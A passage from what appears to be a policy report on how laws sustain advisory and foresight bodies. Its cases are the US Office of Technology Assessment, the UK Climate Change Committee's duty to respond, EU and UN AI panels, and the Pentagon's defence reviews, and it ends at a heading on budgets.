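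Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections after promising to cut government. They wanted to start with Congress's own spending, and in 1995 they ended the office's funding in the annual bill that pays for the legislature. Congress did not have to repeal the 1972 act, which remains law. The same Congress also defunded the much larger Bureau of Mines, which closed within three months with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs, according to Boin and colleagues.

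Because the 1972 act is still law, Congress could restart the Office of Technology Assessment by funding it. Members have tried several times. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. By then another congressional body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had set up its own science and technology assessment team, which gave legislators a reason to think they no longer needed the old office. The dormant law makes revival procedurally easier but does not by itself give Congress a strong reason to do it.

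Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 by amending the law that governs its own work. The commissioner, retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could request information from public bodies, give opinions on bills and ask for time to prepare them. When his five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor. The commission lapsed while the law still provided for it, and the Knesset later removed those provisions. Accounts of its end usually mention its cost and members' irritation at an official who could slow their bills. A better-drafted law would have kept the commissioner in office until the Knesset appointed a successor, though members opposed to the commission could still have cut its budget.

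Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He was an ombudsman with his own office who investigated complaints about environmental harm and commented on legislation. A new constitution took effect in January 2012, and the accompanying reform merged his office into that of a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and made his post a deputy position. The post gained formal protection, because the constitution itself now gives a deputy the task of defending future generations' interests, but the deputy needs the commissioner's agreement for much of what Fülöp could do alone.

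The same overhaul cut short the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this had broken EU law, which requires such an authority to be independent. The ruling did not restore him to his post, but it meant that removing him had legal consequences. No outside law gave the commissioner for future generations comparable protection.

### The Pentagon's testing office

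The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon official who judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983, after several weapons had failed in the field or in trials, and made the director answerable to both the secretary of defense and Congress. The Senate approved the post by 91 to 5, according to a letter on the cuts published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director's office gives powerful people bad news about projects they favour and has the kind of statute a foresight unit might want, though it does not do foresight itself.

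In May 2025, about eleven weeks after closing the Office of Net Assessment, Pete Hegseth told the testing office to "immediately eliminate" any functions that were redundant or not required by law. He also cut it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, DefenseScoop reported. He gave it seven days to end its contractor support, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and projected savings of $300 million a year. The statute probably explains why he shrank this office instead of closing it.

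The Senate Armed Services Committee asked the GAO to review the reorganisation. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, lists authorised civilian posts by team, which total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The letter from members of Congress takes the same 126 from the GAO's briefing slides, so the table may leave out part of the office. The office lost about two-thirds of its posts within weeks by the table's count, or about three-quarters if it started with 126, and has since regained a few.

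The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. Staff told the GAO that they now had more programmes than they could handle, or programmes outside their expertise. For about two months they could not get test data, because the outside institute that managed it had stopped work. They warned that weapons might reach troops with unrecorded faults. These are the views of people who had just lost most of their colleagues, and they describe a risk rather than a known failure. The data gap and the fall in posts are matters of fact.

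Hegseth's order also told the office to drop everything the law did not require, so the duties that Congress had written as a minimum became close to a maximum. The law sets out the office's duties for the largest weapons programmes, but it does not explicitly require oversight of "middle tier" programmes, a faster route that the armed services increasingly use. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle tier programmes. Staff feared that the services would choose this route to avoid the tests that the law requires elsewhere. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but that one-year funding did not make the work a legal duty.

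The GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require this oversight explicitly. An explicit requirement would settle the present dispute, but the next new kind of programme would raise it again. An office assessing AI would face the same problem sooner, because a list of systems or risks written into its founding law could be out of date within a few years. A general duty to examine whatever its head thinks significant would stay useful for longer, but under it a hostile minister could more easily argue that any particular study was unnecessary.

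Congress has tried to repair the damage. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 obliges the secretary to request enough money for the director to fulfil the office's legal duties, but the secretary is the first to judge how much is enough. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August say that he is not meeting this requirement. They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The passage of law they quote requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version but does not mention the public. A law meant to guarantee publication should state where the reports must appear and by when.

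### Survival and being heeded

The evidence suggests that a founding law gives a body some protection, mainly by making it considerably harder for a minister to close it alone. Two of the three American studies found that such a law reduced the risk of closure by about half or somewhat more, although part of that may reflect the support these bodies had from the start. The third, the New Deal study, found no significant effect. A founding law protects a body much less against the legislature, which defunded one of the bodies described here, left another without a head and merged a third. Where the governing party controls parliament, as it usually does in Britain, the same people control both the ministry and the law, so the statute mostly gives the body time and publicity. That can be enough for it to survive. After the 2010 election, British ministers reportedly considered abolishing the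 Food Standards Agency, which a statute had created a decade earlier. According to Greasley and Hanretty, it survived but lost its responsibility for food labelling.

There is much less evidence on whether a law makes officials heed a body's work. The survival studies record when bodies ended, not whether anyone used their work. The Office of Technology Assessment had attentive readers mainly because committees had asked for its studies. Its statute also helped by putting members of both parties in charge of the office. The testing office's law goes further by barring the Pentagon from moving a major weapon into full production until the office's director has reported on the weapon's tests. Officials can still go ahead after a bad report.

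The office's influence also depended on the rank of its staff, which the law had left to the secretary. According to the GAO's slides, as quoted in the August letter, senior civilian deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and this affected how relevant the services thought it was. Hegseth abolished those deputies' posts without changing the director's legal powers. The Israeli commissioner had the opposite problem, because his right to ask for time gave Knesset members a reason to listen to him but may also have given them a reason not to replace him.

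## A legal duty on government to respond

A founding law can keep an advisory body in existence without making anyone read its advice, so some laws also require ministers to respond. The best-known example is the UK's *Climate Change Act 2008*, which created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts.

### How the duty works

The Act commits the UK to an emissions target for 2050, which Parliament raised in 2019 from an 80% cut to net zero. For each five-year period on the way there, ministers must set a carbon budget, which is a legal limit on the country's net greenhouse gas emissions.

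The committee advises on the level of each budget about twelve years before it starts. The minister then proposes a level to Parliament and, if it differs from the committee's, must publish the reasons. The committee advised 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042. The government accepted that advice in June 2026 and Parliament voted the budget into law, according to Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). Governments have set every budget so far at the level the committee advised, apart from technical differences over what to count, so no minister has yet had to justify a weaker one.

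The committee also reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress, what more is needed, and whether the country is likely to meet its targets. The part of the Act headed *The Committee on Climate Change* requires the minister to respond to "the points raised" and to lay the response before Parliament by 15 October of the same year.

This second duty is looser than the first. A minister who rejects the advised budget has to give reasons, but the Act does not require her to accept or reject each point in an annual report, or to explain a refusal. She can also extend the deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects. The government's reply to the 2022 report, *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023), went to the printers on 30 March 2023, five and a half months after the usual date. The next three replies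 also missed the usual date, the reply to the 2024 report by about two months and the other two by about a fortnight.

### One report and its reply

In June 2025 the Climate Change Committee made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government. The government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), dated 29 October, runs to about 300 pages and includes answers from the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its main table lists each recommendation beside the response but has no column for whether ministers accept it, so readers cannot simply count how many they accepted, partly accepted or rejected.

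The first five answers show how hard it would be to count them as accepted or rejected. The committee asked for a budget of 535 million tonnes, and ministers promised to decide by June 2026. It asked them to formally include international flights and shipping in the targets, and they agreed to legislate "at a convenient opportunity". They declined to publish draft policies for the new budget before Parliament voted on it, saying the policies needed more time. They answered a request for a contingency plan by describing the monitoring they already did. They agreed with the aim of cheaper electricity and promised to set out plans "in due course".

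The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), published the following June, gives a better count because it scores what the government did about each recommendation.

| Committee's score, June 2026 | Number | Example | Government's reply, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good progress | 8 | Expand low-carbon electricity | Had already reformed its auctions for new projects |
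| Moderate progress | 13 | Keep new homes off the gas grid | New building standard on its way |
| Some but insufficient progress | 17 | Make electricity cheaper | Plans to follow "in due course" |
| No progress | 4 | Decarbonise public buildings | Existing grants to run until 2027/28, further support under consideration |
| Too early to judge | 1 | | |

Ministers had made good or moderate progress on 21 of the 43. The committee might judge the government harshly because it is assessing it against the committee's own advice, though it accepts other policies that would cut emissions by as much. It complained that in many areas the government had neither followed the advice nor proposed an alternative.

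Ministers sometimes acted after giving vague replies. They had also promised a land use framework "in due course", which they published in March 2026, and they laid the legislation on flights and shipping. A reader in October 2025 could not have told which of these promises ministers would keep.

Other replies have included totals, which were always flattering and relied heavily on counting partial action or acceptance. The UK Government claimed to be "acting or partially acting" on all 35 of the 2024 recommendations. According to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*, its predecessor claimed the same for 85% of the priority recommendations of 2023, mostly by citing existing commitments. The Scottish Government, which answers under a separate Act, does label each recommendation. It accepted or partially accepted all 18 in the committee's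 latest Scottish report.

### What makes ministers care

The duty to respond would probably matter much less without the carbon budgets. With the budgets in place, the committee can measure a shortfall in tonnes and ask ministers what they will do about it, instead of arguing each year about whether the country should cut emissions and by how much.

A comparison in the committee's 2026 report suggests how much difference legal force makes. The UK has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut its emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030, but domestic law does not require this, and the government's plan reaches only 65%. On paper, the same plan meets the legally binding carbon budgets through to 2037. The comparison is imperfect because the budgets up to 2032 were set before the net zero target and are easier to meet. But the budget for 2033 to 2037 is demanding, and ministers still wrote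 a plan that meets it on paper, even if much of the plan relies on measures the committee considers risky or incomplete.

Campaigners can also challenge ministers' climate plans in court. In 2022 environmental groups persuaded the High Court that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, partly because officials had not told the minister enough about how much each policy would contribute. In 2024 the court found the replacement unlawful too, because the minister had wrongly assumed that all its policies would deliver in full. The government published its next plan on the same day as its October 2025 reply to the committee. Both cases concerned the duty to prepare policies that will meet the budgets, not the duty to answer the committee, but the committee's published assessments gave the campaigners evidence.

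Publication works more slowly. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined what members of both houses said about the committee during its first decade. Members of different parties cited it, mainly for trusted facts and to press ministers to go further. This is good evidence that the committee shaped the argument in Parliament, but weaker evidence that it shaped decisions, because the members most likely to quote it already wanted a stronger policy. The same researchers also interviewed people inside and outside government who had worked with the Act. The interviewees credited the Act with giving climate policy a stable direction but were less happy with how governments carried it out.

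A current dispute will test the committee's influence on a costly decision. Electric cars must make up a rising share of UK carmakers' sales, reaching 80% in 2030, and the industry has lobbied to cut that target to as little as 50%. In November 2026 the committee's chair, Nigel Topping, wrote to the transport secretary that weakening the rule would make the carbon budget for 2033 to 2037 harder and more expensive to meet, according to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026). He also used the government's own figures to show that the change would raise fuel consumption by 15 million barrels of oil a year by 2030. Ministers can still weaken the rule, but they would then have to make up the lost emissions cuts elsewhere.

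The system also depends on Parliament continuing to support it. The Conservatives, whose MPs voted for the Act almost unanimously in 2008, promised in October 2025 to repeal it. Andy Burnham recommitted the government to the 2050 target at the climate summit of November 2026 but conceded that the old consensus "has gone", as LBC's *Burnham commits to 2050 net zero target* reported.

### Three weaker or different versions

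The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy has advised on long-term questions since 1972, and has had its own founding law since 1976. It chooses most of its own subjects, and the cabinet normally sends parliament a written response to each report. In 2021 the council published a long study of AI, which it compared to electricity and the combustion engine as a technology that would change all of society. The cabinet replied in 2022. The council has no numerical target to hold ministers to, so they can welcome a report and carry on as before. But it can cover a wide range of subjects, and could take up AI without waiting for legislation on it.

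On paper, Wales binds public bodies to individual recommendations more tightly than the British climate law does, which requires only a response. The Welsh Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner who can review how a public body is taking account of the long term. The body must then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the problem, and it must publish its response.

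The Welsh goals are much vaguer than a carbon budget. They include a prosperous Wales, a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and almost any policy serves at least one of them. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, partly because she considered its duties deliberately general and aspirational. The commissioner's best-known success came the same year, when the first minister cancelled a motorway around Newport that she had opposed. He also cited the cost of well over £1 billion, so it is hard to judge how much she influenced the decision.

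George Osborne, then chancellor, set up the UK's National Infrastructure Commission in 2015 to recommend what the country should build over the next thirty years. The government dropped a plan to put the commission in statute. Ministers instead promised in a published framework to respond to its main assessments within a year. The commission published the first one in July 2018, and the full response came in November 2020, more than two years later. Nobody could take ministers to court for breaking the framework. In April 2025 the government merged the commission with the body that oversaw large public projects, forming the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority. Infrastructure planning continued, but without independent commissioners who could publicly tell the chancellor that her plans fell short.

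### The empty reply

One objection to a duty to respond is that officials can satisfy it with three hundred pages of prose, listing what their department was already doing and promising the rest in due course. The department may even end up worse off, since the staff who wrote the response could have been working on the policies. The record of 2025 and 2026 gives this objection considerable support. In November 2026, MPs on the ESNZ Committee, which oversees the energy department, were still complaining that the government had failed to act on the climate committee's advice.

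But even an evasive reply is on the record, and every June the climate committee compares it with what happened. Parliament can examine the government's progress too. UK Parliament's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) records that the Environmental Audit Committee called the climate committee's chief executive in September 2026 to give evidence on the latest report. A minister who promises nothing can expect a poor assessment, then awkward questions. This pressure is mild, but most foresight units lack even that, because ministers can ignore their work without replying.

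The duty would also work better if the law required ministers to mark every recommendation as accepted, partly accepted or rejected, and to give a date for each promise and a reason for each refusal. An honest refusal is often the most useful answer, because voters and MPs can argue with it more easily than with a promise to publish a plan in due course. In 2023, for example, the government rejected recommendations that, in its view, would "force families to make costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles", according to Holder in *'We have to be realistic'*.

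Northern Ireland's climate law gives the responsible department six months to respond from the day it receives a report, according to the official notes on *Section 47*. That is longer than the British deadline, but because it runs from receipt, it also works for advice that arrives unexpectedly.

### What would government have to answer about AI?

No country has an agreed target for AI that resembles a carbon budget, and it is hard to see what one would measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so emissions can be added up. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that threshold triggers extra duties for the company, but the Act does not use it to limit the number of such models, and better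 training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. Governments also disagree about the goal for AI. Most want more AI and fewer of its dangers, whereas nearly all want lower emissions.

An office assessing advanced AI would therefore need to ask ministers a different kind of question, and one possibility is to make them respond to its forecasts. Suppose the office judged it more likely than not that AI systems would do most of the work of a junior software engineer within four years. The government would have to state whether its plans for training and tax revenue rest on the same assumption and, if not, what it expects instead and why. This borrows the stronger half of the climate law, the duty to give reasons for departing from advice. Ministers could not easily avoid answering by listing existing programmes, because they would have to state the assumptions behind those programmes.

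The office could also hold ministers to targets they had set themselves, such as how quickly the state can test a new model or how long a hospital could run without its AI supplier. Such targets are measurable, though a cautious minister would choose easy ones.

Lawmakers could go further and agree in advance on findings that would require a decision. For example, if the office found that a model gave a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the minister would have to publish a decision within thirty days, even if it was to do nothing. Governments are reluctant to bind themselves in this way. One of the recommendations that ministers sidestepped in 2025 was for climate indicators with fallback measures ready if emissions went off track, even though climate policy already has agreed units and emissions figures going back to 1990.

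If the law set no target, a court could check whether ministers had replied and perhaps whether they had given reasons, but it would have little basis for finding that a policy fell short. The duty would work mainly through pressure from Parliament and the press. That may still be an improvement for the UK, where the AI Security Institute has no statutory basis and ministers have no legal duty to respond to it.

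### Alerts to Brussels and reports to the UN

The EU does nearly the opposite, giving officials strong powers without obliging them to answer their advisers. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert must name a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

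After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, and ask for changes or even the model's withdrawal from the market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission must inform a board of member states before using these powers in response to an alert, but using them is optional, and nobody has to open an investigation or explain publicly why there will not be one.

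No alert appears to be on the public record. This means little so far, because the alert provisions only began to apply in August 2026 and do not require anyone to publish an alert. Secrecy is justified in that an alert might describe a weakness that others could exploit or wrongly accuse a company, but it also means outsiders may never learn whether the Commission ignored one. The EU could fix this by requiring the Commission to tell the panel in writing within, say, thirty days whether it would act and why, and to publish a yearly count of alerts and what it did about them. This would not give the panel any power over companies.

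The United Nations panel has even less leverage. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year it is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for a global meeting of governments. Under the resolution, its reports are to be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel makes no recommendations that a government could accept or reject. This limit was probably needed to get so many countries to agree, and a common account of the evidence is useful to states that cannot afford their own assessment office. A national parliament could still give the reports some force at home by requiring its government to state each year where its plans assume something different from the panel's findings.

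## Mandated periodic reviews and how they become ritual

Britain's climate law relies on an independent adviser whose reports ministers must answer. A legislature can also require the government itself to write a long-range review every few years. Finland's ministers write one each term by custom. The United States has required one by law since the 1980s, long enough to show what happens to a review that officials must produce whether or not their leaders want it.

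A review due on a fixed date should bring distant questions back even when a government is busy with urgent ones. It also gets information out of an executive that has far more analysts than the legislature. According to *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen 2018), a study for the research organisation RAND, Republicans cut the professional staff of the House committee on the armed forces by almost half after winning Congress in 1994, so the committee could not write a defence strategy itself. Some Republicans believed that President Clinton was cutting defence without first asking what the country needed, and they hoped an honest statement of needs would justify a larger budget. In 1995 a commission proposed a review every four years, and Congress wrote this Quadrennial Defense Review into the defence act for fiscal 1997.

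By the time of the last Quadrennial Defense Review, the law required the Pentagon to look 20 years ahead, define a strategy and work out the forces and budget that strategy needed. It was to do this without being limited by the president's current budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) and Defense Strategy* (2014).

### From mandate to publication

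The secretary of defense usually delegated the review to the under secretary for policy. The under secretary's office ran it with the Pentagon's cost analysts and the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers. Hundreds of people took part, working in groups on subjects such as irregular warfare and homeland defence.

The groups' central task was to settle a force-sizing rule, which states how many wars or other tasks the forces must be able to handle at once. From 1993 the rule was two regional wars at nearly the same time. Planners estimated the divisions, ships and aircraft each war scenario would take, so every assumption in a scenario affected some service's budget. Lower estimates of the troops needed to secure suspected weapons sites, or of how long soldiers would have to stay after a war, meant a smaller Army, and the Army's chief of staff, Raymond Odierno, contested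 both estimates during the 2014 review.

Staff sent disputes they could not settle to steering groups, then to the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs, and finally to the secretary. The chairman of the joint chiefs added a legally required assessment, which usually endorsed the result.

Cohen explains the results with a model that the political scientist Robert Putnam devised for treaty negotiations. A review's conclusions must be acceptable both to Congress and the White House, which set the size of the budget, and to the services and offices inside the Pentagon. The options that satisfy both groups are usually close to the existing plan. The 2014 review fits the model well. Some officials wanted to cut the active Army to 420,000 soldiers or fewer, but Pentagon leaders reportedly feared that Odierno would take his opposition to Congress. The deputy secretary, Ashton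 Carter, backed off, and the published figure was 440,000 to 450,000.

### Five editions

The 1997 review came early in Clinton's second term, when defence spending was about $250 billion a year and planners assumed it would not rise. The planners considered replacing the two-war rule, which did not account for the smaller operations then occupying much of the force. But each alternative favoured some services over others, so they kept the rule and added the smaller operations to it. Every service took a cut, but none lost a division, air wing or carrier group. The Army lost 15,000 active soldiers, about 3%, and the Air Force's order for F-22 fighters fell from 438 to 339.

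Donald Rumsfeld wanted the 2001 review to make the forces lighter and faster, and he met the service chiefs and a few aides three or four times a week. They were still arguing over details on 11 September. The next day he told the official in charge to finish the review so that the Pentagon could turn to the war. The official adjusted the draft over a weekend, and the Pentagon published it on 30 September. The Army's Crusader, a heavy artillery piece Rumsfeld considered the opposite of agile, survived the review, but the Pentagon cancelled it the following May.

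By 2006 Rumsfeld had lost interest in the review, and one official who worked on it that year called it "basically, a big report to Congress". Its new ideas, such as a 15% increase in special operations forces, came largely from a semi-independent team led by Andrew Marshall of the Office of Net Assessment and the analyst Michael Vickers. The same team proposed cutting short-range fighters by a third, but all three fighter programmes survived. Robert Gates was more engaged in 2010, but he had already announced his biggest cuts, including the end of F-22 production, in April 2009. Some observers told Cohen that Gates knew the review was a poor place to make such decisions.

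The 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review was due in February (U.S. Army, *2014 QDR Summary*, 2014) and reached Congress on 4 March (Department of Defense, 2014). Russian troops were taking control of Crimea that week, but the review proposed cooperating with Russia where interests aligned. Officials had adjusted the 2001 review only slightly after the September attacks, and they did not reopen the 2014 one. Failing to revise reviews after major events would do even more harm in a field that moves as fast as AI.

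Budgets show most clearly how little effect the reviews had. Cohen found that the Army, the Navy and the Air Force kept roughly equal shares whatever the reviews concluded. The exception was the mid-2000s, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which no review had foreseen, moved money to the Army. Almost every review also lengthened the list of tasks while the forces shrank. Plans from the early 1990s implied about 1,870 Air Force fighters, and the 2014 review about 970, although the two counts are not strictly comparable. Better aircraft explain some of the drop. Cohen's evidence on motives is weaker, because he relied on interviews with former officials and congressional staff and spoke to few people from the services.

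### What the outside checks found

Brown, Lewis and Schrader (1999) concluded in *Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) Analysis* that the first review had failed to connect the Pentagon's separate processes, mainly because no outsiders had pressed for a serious effort. Congress tried to apply that pressure through outside panels and its audit office, the GAO.

The 1997 panel had warned the secretary, while the review was still in draft, that the analysis seemed to focus on cuts by service and percentage, but the panel's own report barely mentioned the review. The 2010 panel had 20 members and too few staff to model forces, so it took the force sizes of 1993 as a minimum, reasoning that the world had become more dangerous since. The ten-member 2014 panel used similar benchmarks and could not agree how big the Air Force should be, even with a retired Air Force general among its members. Both later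 panels recommended larger forces, which gave members of Congress who wanted more defence spending a bipartisan document to quote, but their reports were little help in choosing between kinds of force.

The GAO's check was narrower and more exact. Within 90 days of each report it had to tell Congress whether the Pentagon had covered every subject the law listed, and the secretary then had 30 days to deal with any he had missed (GAO (2010)). In 2010 the GAO judged that the Pentagon had addressed six of 17 subjects, partly addressed seven and missed four, Inside Defense reported. The missing subjects included the role of the reserves and the ratio of combat to support troops. Adding compulsory subjects does not make a strategy better, however, and a department can pass such a check by writing a paragraph on each. GAO (2007) made a more damaging finding about the 2006 edition. The Pentagon had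 never comprehensively compared different ways to organise and size its forces, so officials had published their preferred force without showing the alternatives.

### The National Defense Strategy

At a U.S. House hearing in April 2014, the chairman of the armed services committee said he had told the Pentagon to rewrite and resubmit that year's report, but it did not. In December Congress revised and renamed the requirement. A year later Michèle Flournoy, who had run the 2010 review, told senators that the process took thousands of hours and produced "a lovely coffee table book" listing everything that was important. Randy Forbes, the House Republican who had accused the Pentagon of narrowing the Office of Net Assessment's horizon, had called the review a rubber stamp for existing strategies. In December 2016, before the Pentagon had produced anything under the revised law, Congress replaced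 the review with a National Defense Strategy.

Under the new law, the secretary has less ground to cover but must rank threats and missions, decide where the forces will accept more risk, and set out how investment will follow. The strategy is secret, with a public summary, so it can be blunter about rivals and about which programmes matter less. The first summary, in January 2018, ran to about a dozen pages and put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. Earlier reviews had seldom set priorities so plainly. Congress received the second strategy in March 2022, but the public version did not appear until October. The third, from January 2026, puts the US homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and calls for allies to do more in their own regions.

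Congress set up an outside commission to examine each of the first two strategies. The 2018 commission largely agreed with the priorities but thought the strategy rested on questionable assumptions and weak analysis. The second reported in 2024 that the 2022 strategy was out of date. Both asked for more defence spending, as the earlier panels had. Eric Edelman, the under secretary for policy during the 2006 review, sat on the panels of 2010 and 2014 and then helped lead both commissions. Outside reviewers who are former insiders can catch careless work, but they are less likely to question insiders' long-held assumptions.

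### A yearly duty and a five-year promise

A 1986 act requires the president to send Congress a National Security Strategy every year, covering foreign policy as well as defence. Going by the dates on the covers, presidents produced one in 19 of the 39 years from 1987 to 2025, with 12 in the first 14 years and seven in the 25 since. The latest is dated November 2025. The act also gives a new president 150 days to publish a first strategy. No president has published a full one by that deadline, though Joe Biden issued interim guidance within two months.

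Congress has never penalized a president for failing to submit a strategy. Prompt delivery did not guarantee fresh thinking, since Clinton's administration published a strategy almost every year but used one title for three editions in a row and another for the next three. A president who writes a strategy only when he has something to say may well produce a better one, but Congress then loses the chance to ask for it on a date it chooses.

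Britain has no such law. After its 1998 defence review, it held no full review until 2010, when David Cameron's government promised one every five years. Reviews followed in 2015, 2021 and 2025, so British governments have kept much closer to their promise than American presidents have to their yearly duty. The hardest choices came in 2010, when the government was cutting the defence budget by about 8% in real terms. It scrapped a fleet of maritime patrol aircraft that had not yet entered service, and the 2015 review ordered American replacements. This matches Cohen's finding that shrinking budgets force decisions, but it also shows that those decisions may be bad. In July 2024 Keir Starmer's new government gave the work to three outsiders, led by the former NATO secretary general George Robertson, and in June 2025 it accepted all 62 recommendations. The government then missed its autumn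 deadline for the investment plan that would show how to pay for them.

### New Zealand's briefings

New Zealand applied the idea to civilian departments. Under the Public Service Act of 2020, each had to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. According to Treasury (2025), the head of the department chose the subject, consulted the public on both the subject and a draft, and set out trends, risks and policy options impartially. This design avoided two American weaknesses, because departments did not have to agree on a common text or get a minister's approval to describe an unwelcome future. But the briefings had no link to the budget and ministers had no duty to answer them, so a department could fully meet the requirement without affecting any decision.

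Departments had completed only one round of briefings when the government introduced a bill in July 2025 to change the system. RNZ (2026) reported that the bill would replace 34 briefings with one, written by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The cabinet paper seeking approval for the bill, the Office of the Minister for the Public Service's *Public Service Amendment Bill*, listed value for money and less prescriptive law among its aims. Of 94 submissions to the parliamentary committee, 68 opposed the bill, but most submissions concerned its removal of diversity provisions rather than the briefings (RNZ (2025)). The Clerk of the House and the Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, both raised concerns about the change to the briefings. The Taxpayers' Union's *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* warned that a single briefing would concentrate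 control, and proposed as a compromise that departments write joint briefings by sector.

The government kept its plan, and New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) came into force on 3 June. The requirement now applies to only one department, whose head must give the prime minister a briefing at least once in each three-year period from 1 June 2026, so the first could arrive as late as May 2029. The department must still work independently of ministers and consult the public on a draft, but it no longer has to consult on the choice of subject. It must also give other departments guidance on long-term thinking.

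After one round of briefings, it was too early to tell whether they were becoming a ritual or only getting started. Official interest was not high, though. In July 2026 the McGuinness Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the government's list of published briefings left out Inland Revenue's latest, on the tax system (*OIA 2026/14*, 2026). The institute thought this was an administrative error.

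### Signs of ritual, and the remedies

| Sign | Example | Remedy tried | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | No National Security Strategy in 20 of 39 years | A yearly deadline in law | Presidents ignored it without penalty |
| Consensus wording | The 2014 review's force-sizing rule, which confused even officials | A secret strategy with a short public summary | Clearer priorities in 2018, but less for outsiders to check |
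| No options rejected | No full comparison of alternative forces in 2006 | Outside panels and a semi-independent team | Panels asked for more of most things, and the services blocked the team's boldest cuts |
| No link to money | Near-equal budget shares for the services | An instruction not to be bound by the president's budget request | Officials still worked within the budget they expected |

Another sign of ritual is the reuse of earlier work. Congress required a separate review of which military service should do what, and the GAO found in 2014 that the Pentagon had based the review mostly on a strategy it had already written. By then House members had begun moving to abolish that review, according to Inside Defense.

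Congress sets the budgets, so it is partly to blame when they don't follow the strategy's priorities. A former staff member told Cohen that in the early 2010s many members of the House committee agreed that the Navy needed more submarines to counter China, but they could not agree whose budget to cut.

The most decisive American document of the period was not required by law. In 2011 Congress imposed deep spending cuts, and Barack Obama worked through the consequences in meetings with his defence secretary and commanders. The guidance they published in January 2012 was less than a tenth as long as most of the mandated reviews. It moved the military's focus towards Asia and ruled out sizing the forces for long occupations. It also assumed that Europe would stay peaceful, two years before Russia took Crimea, so a review can avoid every sign of ritual and still be wrong. Cohen concludes that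 reviews matter most when a leader is personally involved, when a new administration is setting its course and when money is short. A legislature can time a review to follow an election, as the American law did, but it cannot make a president take an interest.

### What officials learn from the exercise

Defenders of mandated reviews concede much of this but argue that the work of producing a review is worth more than the document. Brown, Lewis and Schrader (2003) write in *Quadrennial Defense Review 2001* that the second review, like the first, was useful as a source of information. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the reviews as the main dialogue between a secretary of defense and the Congress that pays for defence. Cohen likewise thinks the discussions a review provokes may matter more than its answers.

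Reviews have also trained people. Flournoy worked on the 1993 review as a middle-ranking official and ran the 2010 one. Kathleen Hicks, who was on the staff in 1993, became deputy secretary of defense in 2021. The Marine Corps placed an officer in the secretary's office during the 2006 review so that he could represent the Corps better in the next one, and officials now often call it the most effective service in these negotiations. The drawback is that a small group learns the most. Cohen lists 13 people who had each worked on three or more reviews, and notes that they tend to write the strategy when their party is in power and criticise it otherwise.

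Cohen also defends the reviews' caution. He found 66 checkable predictions in them and judged 40 true, 12 partly true and only 8 false, with 6 too early to call. But the reviews mostly left out the events that sent American forces abroad, such as the September 11 attacks and the rise of Islamic State. If Rumsfeld had got a much smaller Army in 2001, the wars that followed would have been even harder. This is a good reason to keep a balanced force, but a weaker reason to have hundreds of people reach the same conclusion every four years.

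The best evidence that reviews educate staff comes from the 2012 guidance, which bypassed most of them. A former official told Cohen that this allowed quick decisions but caused problems afterwards, because few people in the department knew what the move towards Asia was meant to involve. Officials who had spent months arguing over a plan would have known, even if the document they produced was bland. New Zealand's new law removes most of this benefit, because only one department now has to practise writing about the long term, while the rest will receive guidance on how to think about it.

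## Links to the budget

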